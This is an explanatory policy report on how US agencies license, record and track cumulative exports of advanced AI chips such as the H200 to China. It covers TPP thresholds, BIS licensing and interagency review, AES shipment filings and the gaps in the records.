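# Tracking cumulative exports of advanced AI chips across government agencies

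## AI chips, export licenses and the agencies involved

The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI systems. A firm needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send these chips to China or certain other countries. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Other departments review the applications, and exporters report shipments in a separate system. Tracking cumulative exports means keeping a running total across all these records of how many chips, or how much computing power, the government has allowed a country or company to receive and how much exporters actually shipped.

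The reasons for the restrictions are mainly military. In the rule that began them, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) cited the Chinese government's effort to modernize its armed forces by drawing on civilian industry. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, lists modeling nuclear explosions as one military task that faster chips make easier.

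### Which chips the rules cover

US export rules sort goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that shows which control applies. The code for AI chips is 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the text of the entry, which covers graphics processing units (GPUs), tensor processing units and several other types of processor. Whether a particular chip falls under the code depends mostly on its measured performance.

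The arithmetic that matters is the multiply-accumulate: multiply two numbers and add a third (D = A × B + C). BIS rates a chip by how many of these it can do in a second, weighted by the size of the numbers. The rating is called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak, in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The 2 reflects the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS may be the TOPS or FLOPS figure on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size in bits of the largest input to the multiplication. An exporter adds up the TPP of every processing unit on the chip, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. In BIS's examples, a chip that performs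 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and a chip at or above it falls under paragraph 3A090.a. So does a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, where performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. Paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker chips, those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. For example, a data-center chip with a TPP of 1,600 and 250 square millimeters of logic dies has a density of 6.4 and falls under 3A090.a, while one with the same TPP and 600 square millimeters has a density of about 2.7 and falls under neither paragraph. Neither paragraph covers a chip with a TPP below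 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory and does not depend on TPP.

Nvidia's H200, the chip at the center of the 2026 dispute over sales to China, is far above the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's calculation that 12,000,000 TPP is the peak computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is roughly 16,000 TPP per chip. Under the formula, a chip reaches 16,000 TPP with 500 MacTOPS on 16-bit numbers (2 × 500 × 16), which a datasheet would list as 1,000 trillion operations a second. Because 750 is rounded, the estimate is probably accurate to within a few percent.

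The technical notes require exporters to calculate TPP from the chip's rate for dense matrices, not the higher rate that some chips reach on sparse ones, where many of the entries are zero. Using a sparse rate twice the dense one would raise the H200's TPP from 16,000 to 32,000. That error would change how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the chip, because its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for China and Macau only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips above those limits still face a presumption of denial.

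Chips are also exported inside servers, which have a second code, 4A090. It covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain 3A090 chips, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) then added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other ECCNs to cover products classified there that contain a controlled chip. A server with eight H200s is one item under 4A090 but contains eight chips and about 128,000 TPP, so a total that mixes items with chips will be wrong by a factor that depends on the server. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, license applicants must state the aggregate TPP of each item they want to export, which makes conversion possible.

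### What counts as an export

An export is usually a shipment from the United States to another country. A reexport moves a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the item's use or user within a single country. All three can require a license. The rules also cover some goods that never enter the United States because, as GAO explains, BIS claims control over certain foreign-made items whose makers used US technology, software or equipment.

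A transfer can occur without the chips moving. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a control, new in November 2026, on data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. If a data center abroad starts doing this with chips it already has, its owner or operator must get authorization from BIS.

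The end user is the party that will use the chips, as distinct from the buyer, the shipper or any intermediary. Cloud computing makes the end user harder to identify because a chip's owner may rent it out to others. Under the January 2026 rule, an applicant seeking case-by-case review for China or Macau must therefore list the remote users who are in, or have their ultimate parent in, a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes BIS guidance of May 31, 2026, that a company headquartered in China needs a license even for a facility elsewhere. "Chips for China" can mean chips sent to addresses in China or chips sent to Chinese companies anywhere, and the two give different totals.

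A total based only on licenses would miss chips exported under a license exception or exempt from the license requirement. A license exception allows a company to export a controlled item without an individual license if it meets set conditions. GAO describes two that apply to AI chips. Under Notified Advanced Computing, a company tells BIS about the proposed export and waits up to 25 days for an answer; BIS had received 66 such notifications by the time of GAO's report. Under Advanced Computing Authorized, which does not cover exports to China, the company does not have to notify BIS. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for exports to five countries in Southeast Asia and Latin America but exempts recipients with US headquarters. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that these recipients must report monthly instead.

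### Who does what

BIS drafts the export rules and decides on license applications. The Defense Department, which the current administration also calls the Department of War, reviews applications for military risk. The Energy Department also reviews them and gives BIS technical advice on semiconductors. The State Department reviews them for foreign policy concerns. The Census Bureau, which is also part of Commerce, compiles trade figures from the data that exporters file in the Automated Export System (AES). Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, checks outgoing goods and can seize them.

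Census figures are the closest thing to a public record of what has left the country, but they track goods only to their stated destination. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) uses them to put US exports of chip-making equipment to China at $4.2 billion in 2024, and notes that this figure excludes sales through third markets. BIS also does not always set policy alone. It announced the November 2026 rule as the work of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

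### The controls from October 2022 to November 2026

BIS released the first controls on October 7, 2022, covering Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made slower versions for China, the A800 and H800, and in October 2023 BIS rewrote 3A090 around TPP and performance density to cover those too. Nvidia then released the H20. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and extended its controls over foreign-made goods. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into three tiers and set a cumulative limit on computing power for many countries. On May 13 it promised to rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. That spring BIS also required a license for the H20, and in August it approved the chip for China on terms that gave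 the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and its competitor AMD the MI325X, in return for a 25 percent fee. The rule that put this into effect followed on January 15, 2026, and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The most recent rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the places that need a license. It also requires a license for any data center, anywhere, that gives companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries more than 12,000,000 TPP.

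These changes make a running total harder to define than a count for a single month. The clearest case is the H20, which Nvidia designed to fall below the 2023 thresholds. H20s sold to China before BIS began requiring licenses for them in 2025 would not appear in a count of licenses, but those sold that autumn would. Anyone reporting a total "since 2022" has to specify whether it covers every chip that was controlled when it shipped, or every chip of a given performance regardless of date.

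### Five quantities

Public debate tends to run together five different numbers, and the figures for China show how far apart they can be.

Chips requested are those that applicants have asked permission to export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), a press release of November 19, puts the number requested for China at 3.4 million. A request is only a statement of intent, but applicants for the more powerful AI chips must attach a purchase order or similar contract, which may be conditional on the license.

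Chips authorized are those BIS has licensed. The committee counts a little over 879,000, about a quarter of the chips requested, and AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026. The count can't be converted exactly into computing power because the committee's document did not specify which models the approved companies had applied for, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026). If every chip was an H200 or an MI325X, both of which BIS lists as examples below the 21,000 limit, the total is under 18.5 billion TPP.

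Chips shipped are the chips exporters have sent. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that none of the licensed H200s had arrived by May, and July testimony from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that shipments had begun but were very few. Business Today adds that Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months to October and then halted shipments, including those with licenses. Those sales show that a substantial number of chips were shipped, but calculating how many requires the price, which may have varied between buyers.

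Installed chips are those running in a data center. A delivered chip may sit in a warehouse until its owner has the power and buildings to use it, so the number installed can lag behind the number shipped by months. The number installed now matters legally in its own right because the 12,000,000 TPP limit applies to the computing power of a data center or a group of linked data centers.

Chips still in the declared place are those that remain with the end user and at the site the exporter named to the government. Their number can fall without anybody filing a form, for example when an owner resells chips or a smuggler moves them across a border. This count is also the hardest to observe, and the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed end users in China. An official could know exactly how many chips BIS had licensed for a Chinese company and still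 have little idea how many the company holds today.

What would the US government need to state any of these totals with confidence for a given country or company on a given date?

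## How a license is decided and what record it leaves

Most of these totals start from licenses, which set how many chips a buyer may receive. Suppose a US company wants to sell 1,000 H200s to a cloud company in China for $25,000 each (both numbers are invented). The US company needs a license, and the licensing process determines what officials can count later.

### The application

The company applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online portal. The instructions for the form are in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The company must name the purchaser, any intermediate consignee that handles the goods on the way, the ultimate consignee that receives them, and the end user if that is a different party. It can't name a bank or freight forwarder as the ultimate consignee. It must also describe the end use in detail, and "research" alone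 is too vague. For each item, it enters the ECCN, model number, manufacturer, quantity, unit, unit price and a technical description. An application to send AI chips to China must also include several certifications.

Applicants state the quantity in whatever unit the trade commonly uses, so a company that sells H200s in eight-chip servers could correctly enter 125 servers instead of 1,000 chips. The form has no block for TPP, and its one performance block takes Adjusted Peak Performance, an older measure for digital computers. TPP probably goes in the technical description, where applicants list the characteristics that the ECCN uses. A licensing officer can easily find it there, but software adding up thousands of licenses might miss it.

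BIS gives each application a control number, a letter followed by six digits, which agencies use to track it. If BIS returns an application without action, for example because a document is missing, and the company reapplies, BIS treats the resubmission as a new application. The form asks for the earlier control number. A total of requested chips will count the same chips twice unless it uses that number to match the two applications.

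### Entry into CUESS and referral through USXPORTS

The review period starts when BIS registers the application by entering it into its electronic processing system, according to *Part 750*, the part of the export regulations on how BIS handles applications. That system, the Commerce USXPORTS Exporter Support System (CUESS), is unclassified. The Department of Commerce (2025) describes it as a platform of cloud applications and services.

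BIS has nine days to check the classification and ask the company for anything missing. In that time it must also approve the application, announce that it intends to deny the application, tell the company that it doesn't need a license, or refer the application to other agencies. Under the regulations, BIS is to decide without a referral as often as it can, but Defense, Energy and State have the right to review any application. An agency that does not want to review a certain type of application gives BIS a "delegation of authority" to handle that type alone.

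BIS refers an application by sending it from CUESS to USXPORTS, a classified Defense Department system where reviewers at the three departments enter their recommendations. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), BIS uses USXPORTS only for these referrals and does the rest of its processing in CUESS. Defense officials told GAO that USXPORTS was originally meant to be the official licensing database for every agency. BIS does not use it as its system of record, the system whose entry is authoritative when copies disagree. HigherGov's *BIS Commerce USXPORTS Exporter Support System (CUESS)*, a copy of the government's project description, calls the move to CUESS an intermediate step toward a single system. The government still had both systems when GAO reported in June 2025.

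CUESS is the better starting point for counting because USXPORTS would lack any application that the other agencies chose not to review, and it could hold outdated terms if BIS changed them after the referral. BIS does not list the delegations in its regulations, so an outsider can't tell whether any cover AI chips.

### Recommendations, disputes and deadlines

A reviewing agency has 10 days from the referral to ask for missing information and 30 days to make a recommendation. It can recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial has to explain why and cite the statute and regulation it relies on. If it doesn't do this within the 30 days, BIS assumes it has no objection.

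The agencies' recommendations can be hard to interpret. An agency with no recorded objection may have agreed, or it may have run out of time. Officials told GAO that they sometimes recommended denial to get more information about an application, so a recommendation to deny doesn't always mean that the agency opposes the sale.

If the agencies disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA send nonvoting representatives. The chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, hears the agencies' views and decides alone. An agency that disagrees can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which consists of assistant secretaries or officials of similar rank. The next appeal is to the Export Administration Review Board, where the Secretary of Commerce sits with the secretaries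 of State, Defense and Energy. Both bodies decide by majority vote. The final appeal is to the President.

The steps and deadlines come from Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls*, which President Clinton issued in 1995. BIS repeats them in section 750.4 of its regulations. The deadlines are all in calendar days.

| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
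| First checks and referral | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, Energy, State | 30 | 39 |
| Decision on a dispute | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| First appeal | A Senate-confirmed official of the dissenting agency | 5 | 58 |
| Vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Second appeal | Head of the dissenting agency | 5 | 74 |
| Vote | Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
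| Appeal to the President | Head of the dissenting agency | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, which is also the overall limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President. Cases can take much longer because the clock stops while the company answers questions or negotiates conditions, while US officials check the recipient abroad, and while a foreign government prepares assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. If officials decided to check the Chinese cloud company and made the request promptly, the check could take months without counting toward the 90 days.

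These deadlines rest mainly on the executive order. The export control statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Administration of export controls*, contains only a "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with the order. Such statements normally don't bind the executive branch, so a president could probably change the timetable with a new order.

GAO reports that BIS processed 24,782 license applications in fiscal year 2013 and 37,943 in fiscal year 2023, an increase of 53 percent. Export Administration, the division that reviews them, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. That is about 114 applications per position in 2013 and about 174 in 2023, if staffing in 2023 was close to the 2024 level. The ratio is only a rough guide to workload because the division also writes regulations and works with foreign governments. The application totals cover everything BIS licenses,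 not only chips. Part of the growth may come from firearms, since responsibility for many firearms exports moved from State to BIS in March 2020.

### What a license contains

BIS can approve an application, deny it or return it without action. Before denying an application, BIS notifies the company that it intends to do so, and the company has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final 45 days after the notice unless BIS tells the company it has changed its decision. If BIS approves the application, it issues a license with its own number, often electronically through SNAP-R.

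| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| License number and licensee | The number BIS assigns, and the company responsible for using the license properly |
| Item | The ECCN and a description of the goods |
| Quantity | The maximum number of units |
| Value | The maximum dollar amount, based on the unit price |
| Parties | The purchaser, consignees and end users |
| End use | What the recipients may use the goods for |
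| Conditions | Any limits or duties that BIS adds |
| Expiration date | Normally four years after BIS issues the license |

An official may need more than the license to work out what BIS allowed. Unless a condition narrows it, the authorization covers the items, end uses and parties described in the application and in any letters of explanation the applicant sent. Totals by company are also harder to calculate when a license names several end users. If the Chinese cloud company listed four subsidiaries, the license might give a single quantity of 1,000 chips without dividing them among the four.

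Conditions matter for tracking because they can require a recipient to report to BIS or can restrict transfers between the companies on the license. If BIS later makes the same chips eligible for a license exception, any conditions that would not apply under the exception stop binding the exporter, even though the license is still valid and still lists them.

### Seven licenses with missing conditions

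The conditions on a license may also differ from those the agencies agreed on. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee agreed to them. They discovered this when looking up earlier licenses as precedents for new applications. The end users were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and other countries. GAO does not describe the goods, so the cases may not involve chips.

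BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven and said it had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two. It said the removed conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given in three of the five. In the remaining two of those five, they concerned items or end uses that the exporter had not requested or that did not apply to the transaction. BIS based the removals on a November 2014 memorandum to the other agencies about standard license terms. Defense officials said the memorandum did not allow BIS to remove a condition without consulting the agency that had recommended it, and they were not sure the other agencies had ever agreed to its directives.

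If BIS's account is right, the removals may have made little practical difference. The cases still show that a final license can differ from the terms agreed in the interagency review without the reviewers knowing. Defense picked the seven cases itself, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

BIS told GAO it had agreed in 2023 to refer such disagreements to the dispute process instead of removing conditions. GAO doubted this would solve the problem, since in all seven cases BIS had removed the conditions after the dispute process had settled them. GAO recommended that BIS consult the other agencies before changing any condition they had recommended. Commerce agreed, but in December 2025 told GAO it did not plan to respond further, and the recommendation remains open.

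### What happens to the quantity

A license limits both the quantity and the dollar value of shipments. BIS usually allows the total value to exceed the stated amount by up to 10 percent, but it does not allow extra units. Under the invented license, the company could ship up to 1,000 chips worth up to $27.5 million. If the price rose to $30,000 per chip, the company would reach the value limit after 916 chips. It would normally need BIS's approval to ship the other 84, unless the increase came from something like transport costs or exchange rates.

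The company can make some changes without BIS's approval, such as lowering the price, using a new address for the buyer in the same country, or updating the ECCN after BIS revises its control list. To ship more chips, it needs a replacement license. The application must cite the original license, and the company must keep both licenses. If the original allowed 1,000 chips and the replacement allows 1,200, the authorized quantity should be counted as 1,200, not as the 2,200 obtained by adding the two licenses together.

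The answer is less clear if the company had already shipped 400 chips under the original license. Neither BIS's rules on replacement licenses nor the form's instructions specify whether the 1,200 includes those 400, so the total could be 1,200 or 1,600. An official would have to read the replacement license to find out.

Reexports can also cause double counting. If the cloud company wanted to move all 1,000 chips to a subsidiary in another country that was not on the license, it might need a second license for the same chips. On the reexport form, applicants have to identify the license that covered the original export only if they know it. Without that link, the two licenses would appear to authorize 2,000 chips.

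A license still shows its original quantity after it is partly used. If a company has shipped 400 of 1,000 licensed chips, an official needs shipment data to work out that 600 remain. Failed deliveries complicate this calculation. Under BIS's *Part 758*, if a carrier fails to deliver a shipment, the exporter can give BIS evidence of the failure and then send the same or identical goods to the same consignee under the same license. An official who counted both departures would overstate how many chips the customer received.

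When the license expires, the company loses the right to ship whatever remains. Narrow exceptions cover goods already on board a ship or waiting at the pier to be loaded. BIS can also extend a license if the company has a good reason, such as a long production lead time. According to vLex's *Export Administration Regulations*, a copy of a BIS rule, AES automatically checks whether a license has expired. If the company had shipped 400 of its 1,000 authorized chips when the license expired, it could not ship the other 600 under that license, but BIS would still have authorized 1,000. A report on authorizations should therefore distinguish the total number of chips BIS has authorized from the number exporters can still ship.

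BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice. A license obtained through a false statement is void from the day BIS issued it. The authorized quantity then falls to zero, though some of the chips may already be in China. Deleting the license from the record would hide those shipments, so the original entry needs to stay in the running total, with the cancellation recorded separately.

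### What officials can learn from the record

An official with a complete set of licenses and applications could find out which companies BIS had allowed to receive H200s, how many, from whom, for what purpose and until when. The House committee's November 2026 figure for China is a count of this kind. The licenses alone would not show whether any of the chips had shipped, or when.

Licenses also do not fix where the chips stay. BIS generally allows end users named on a license to transfer the goods among themselves without notifying it, provided the license gives their names and locations and no condition prevents the transfer. Chips licensed for a company in one city could move legally to a sister company in another. BIS inspects some recipients, but GAO counts only 1,509 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, a figure that covers all controlled goods and includes checks made before BIS issued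 a license. An official would need the data that the exporter files for each shipment to find out how many of the 1,000 chips left the United States and when.

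## How a shipment is recorded and which shipments are missed

Exporters report each shipment by filing Electronic Export Information in the Automated Export System (AES). BIS uses these filings to enforce export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can read them, but the public cannot. But much of the trade in AI chips takes place between foreign countries and requires no filing.

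### Who files, and when

The Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2026; 15 CFR Part 30) set out who files, when, and what the filing contains. BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities* (15 CFR Part 758) adds rules for controlled goods.

The filer is normally the "US principal party in interest", the person in the United States who benefits most from the sale. This is usually the seller, which can file itself or authorize an agent. In a routed export, the foreign buyer instead chooses a US agent to file. That agent can also be the license applicant, so the company listed in AES as the principal party may not be the licensee in CUESS. Matching the two records by license number is therefore safer than by company name.

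Whatever a shipment is worth, exporters must file in AES for goods that need a BIS license and, with narrow exceptions, for anything on the Commerce Control List going to China. For licensed goods, they must file at least two hours before a plane's scheduled departure, or 24 hours before loading on a ship. AES then issues a transaction number, which the carrier needs before it can load the goods. If AES is down, many other exports can go ahead, but licensed goods have to wait. Some approved exporters can file up to five days after a shipment leaves, but not for licensed goods.

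Suppose the US company from the invented example ships 400 of its 1,000 licensed H200s to the Chinese cloud company by air, at $25,000 each, and spends $50,000 getting them to the airport. These are the main fields for tracking chips:

| Field | What the exporter enters | The invented shipment |
|---|---|---|
| US principal party in interest | Name, tax number and the address the goods leave from | The US company |
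| Ultimate consignee | The party abroad that receives the goods, as known at the time of export | The Chinese cloud company |
| Country of ultimate destination | The country on the license | China |
| Tariff number and quantity | A ten-digit code and the number of units, in the unit prescribed for that code | 400 chips, or possibly 50 if they travel in eight-chip servers |
| Value | Selling price plus transport to the US port or airport | $10,050,000 |
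| License value | The value on the license that corresponds to these goods | $10,000,000 |
| ECCN | The export control classification | 3A090 |
| License code and number | The type of authorization and its number | The BIS license |
| Origin | Domestic or foreign | Foreign, if the chips were made abroad and left unchanged |

The two value fields often differ because only one includes transport costs. The Census Bureau's *Determining Value & License Value* (2015) reminded exporters of licensed goods to report both.

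### What the fields leave out

The export record has no field for total processing performance (TPP), so officials would have to work it out from the description of the goods, which must match the one on the license exactly. For products in the nine ECCNs with ".z" paragraphs, the description must begin with ".z". A search for AI chips therefore has to cover 3A090, 4A090 and descriptions beginning with ".z", because searching by ECCN alone would miss some servers.

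The quantity in the filing is also hard to compare with the quantity on the license. An exporter shipping arms under a State Department license enters a separate quantity in the unit used on that license, along with the license's line number. The Census Bureau's regulations list no equivalent fields for BIS licenses, so a license could count chips while the filing counts servers.

AES filings for chips don't require serial numbers. BIS does require them for certain firearms that companies export temporarily, and can require them for other firearms exports through a license condition. BIS would have to decide whether to extend this requirement to chips, but exporters already enter serial numbers in AES for some firearms.

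The consignee field reliably identifies the end user only when the exporter knows who will use the chips and when they will get them. If the buyer is a reseller with no known customer, the reseller is listed as the ultimate consignee. The exporter also states whether the consignee is a direct consumer, a government entity, a reseller or something else, which at least lets officials separate chips sold to users from chips that may be resold. BIS considers Hong Kong part of China, but exporters may have to list it as a separate destination in AES, so a total for China has to include both.

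### A filing describes a planned shipment

Exporters of licensed goods file before departure, so the recorded export date is the scheduled one. They must correct the filing if anything changes, and cancel it if the goods never leave or if they return without entering a foreign country. If an exporter forgot to cancel a filing for 400 chips, those chips would stay in the total even though they were never delivered.

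Split shipments can cause a similar error. If an airline sends 250 of the 400 chips on one flight and the other 150 within seven days, the original filing covers both. If the 150 leave later, the exporter must file again for them and amend the first filing. Without the amendment, AES would show 550 chips. The filings also don't confirm delivery, so an official would need the carrier's or buyer's records to learn whether the chips arrived.

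### How AES deducts shipments from a license

When the company files for the 400 H200s, it enters the license number and license type. AES checks the expiration date, rejects the filing if the number is invalid, and deducts the shipment from the license's running balance.

BIS's *Decrementing Export Licenses in the Automated Commercial Environment (ACE)* (2016) dates the start of these deductions to July 28, 2016. AES began showing filers how much value remained on a license, and whether the current shipment or an earlier one had exceeded the licensed value. Exporters had suggested the feature, which already existed for State Department licenses, and BIS presented it as a way for them to track their own licenses and find mistakes. The messages did not stop shipments, and AES could accept filings for more than the license allowed, leaving a negative balance.

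At BIS's request, CBP planned to make AES reject any filing that took the total value shipped under a license above the usual limit of 110 percent of the license's value. CBP's *Update to AESTIR Appendix A* set the change for September 25, 2026. Until then, such a filing only produced a message telling the exporter to check it.

Both notices describe a balance in dollars, and neither mentions a check on the number of units, for which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Shipping tolerances* allows no overrun. This could let extra chips through. Under the invented license's $27.5 million limit, the company could file for 1,100 chips if it enters the licensed price of $25,000 per chip each time, or 1,375 if the actual price has fallen to $20,000 and it enters that instead. Either way, shipping the 1,001st chip would breach the license. The dollar check alone would not catch the breach, but BIS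 could catch it by adding up the quantities in the filings.

The balance is already a running total for one license. BIS could, in principle, combine the balances for every license naming a given buyer to estimate how much of the authorized value exporters had used. The estimate would leave out chips shipped from outside the United States.

### Chips that never enter the United States

The filing requirement applies to goods leaving the 50 states, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Most Nvidia chips are made abroad, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). A chip could go from a factory in Taiwan to a nearby server assembler and then to a data center in Malaysia without anyone having to file in AES.

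The chip could still need a US license, because BIS controls many foreign-made chips. In its step-by-step guide to the export rules, BIS says reexporters and firms exporting from abroad may skip the steps on export filings. If BIS licensed 1,000 chips for shipment straight from Taiwan and the seller delivered them all, CUESS would show 1,000 authorized and AES would show none shipped. The license balance in AES would not change, so an official could mistake a fully used license for an unused one.

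Until November 2026, some shipments needed neither a license nor a filing. Advanced chips did not need a license for export to Malaysia unless the buyer or another feature of the sale triggered a different control, so a seller could send servers there directly from Taiwan without leaving a record at BIS or in AES. The November rule requires a license for most of these sales, but it does not create records of earlier ones. Only the companies' sales records, or those of other governments, could show how many there were.

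Goods can pass through the United States without a filing. The Census Bureau excludes shipments in transit from one foreign country to another, as long as they don't enter the United States for consumption or storage. This exclusion would cover a pallet of chips transferred between planes at a US airport on its way from Taiwan to Malaysia.

Under a separate exemption, exports to Canadian users generally need no filing unless they require a license or fall under one of BIS's special reporting rules. Chips that only pass through Canada on the way to another country need a filing if a direct shipment to that country would have needed one.

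### Reexports and transfers

AES also has no record of what happens after a chip's first delivery abroad. If a US company sends chips to a distributor in Singapore that sells them to an Indonesian data center, AES would list Singapore as the destination, provided the US company didn't know about the Indonesian buyer. The distributor might need a reexport license, but it would not file in AES. The same applies if the data center later sells the chips to another company in Indonesia.

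The supply chain makes such resales common. Avellar and Grunewald describe chip designers that sell directly to some users, server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and distributors that typically sell through many smaller resellers around the world. They consider it infeasible to follow every chip through this network. AES would contain only the first sale for some purchases and no sale for others.

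The November 2026 rule can require a foreign data center to apply to BIS before renting computing power to Chinese companies. BIS would then have the application, but AES would have no new entry because the chips would not have moved.

### What companies must report under exceptions and special programs

The records kept for chips exported without an individual license depend on the license exception used. Under Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a company's advance notice to BIS contains the parties to the sale, the volume and value of the shipment, and data about the chip, including its TPP (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The exporter then enters code C67 in AES and puts BIS's confirmation number in the license number field. Officials can use this number to match the shipment to the notice, much as they would match a shipment to a license.

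BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, in its November 2024 version, excludes data-center chips that meet the 3A090.a thresholds, so the NAC exception could not be used for an H200 bound for China. The exception does cover reexports, so a NAC notice could be the US government's only record of some chips moving between two foreign countries.

Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) requires no advance notice, so it leaves a much smaller record. *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* tells exporters to enter code C68, with "ACA" in place of a license number. Officials can count these shipments when the chips leave the United States, but they have no earlier record to compare them with. A foreign company that uses ACA for a reexport or an in-country transfer files nothing in AES.

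Even when an export needs no license, the exporter must enter the chip's ECCN in AES if the chip is controlled for reasons beyond anti-terrorism. For exports to China, the exporter must enter it whatever the reason for control. Any H20s shipped from the United States to China before BIS required licenses for them should therefore be in AES under the ECCN that applied at the time.

A "validated end user" is a recipient that BIS approves in advance, so that suppliers don't need a license for each sale. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025) announced two new AES codes for data centers with this status. Avellar and Grunewald, writing before the November 2026 rule, note that such data centers had to keep inventory logs and send BIS reports every six months. These reports could have shown how many chips a site still had, which export filings can't. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The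 Cloud* (2026), the November rule removed the data-center program, along with two license exceptions that BIS had created under the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS has also tried putting many suppliers on one license. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C79* (2026) describes licenses for chip factories in China, whose US agents apply on their behalf. Each factory gives its license number to every company that supplies it, and exporters enter that number in AES. Officials can use the number to find all the US exports to that factory. The license also covers reexports and in-country transfers, which don't appear in AES, so a total from AES would be incomplete. These licenses are for factory supplies, but an AI data center could be given a similar number.

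### Monthly reports

The monthly reports on chips for US-headquartered companies in the five countries that the November rule added could fill part of the gap, depending on who files them. Katten says the recipients must file, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must. The reports would be more useful for tracking under Morrison Foerster's reading. For example, a Taiwanese server builder that sent H200s to an American company's data center in Malaysia would be a reexporter or foreign exporter, so its report could cover a shipment that never appears in AES.

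The monthly reports don't cover sales to other companies in the five countries, which need licenses instead. BIS would know the quantity each license authorizes, and it could require the seller to report each delivery as a condition of the license. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also requires licenses for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities.

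### What stays in company files

Some of the most useful information reaches the government only if an official asks for it. The Census Bureau requires everyone involved in an export to keep the shipping documents, including invoices, orders and packing lists, for five years. BIS, CBP and other agencies can demand them during that time. A packing list could show how many chips were in each server. For the first chips controlled in October 2022, companies could start discarding these documents in October 2027 unless another rule requires them to be kept longer.

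Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's general recordkeeping rules do not cover inventory logs. A company might therefore have complete records of a sale but no record of where the chips are now. Under the November rule, BIS also expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers, according to National Law Review. Suppliers must keep this information to show that they had no reason to suspect a prohibited use, but they don't routinely send it to BIS.

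Applicants for licenses to sell H200s to China have to give BIS considerably more information before exporting, including how many of the same chips they shipped for use in the United States and the buyer's security arrangements and procedures for screening remote users. ArentFox Schiff's list of the requirements does not include a report after delivery, although BIS can add one to an individual license.

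### How the H200's route changes the record

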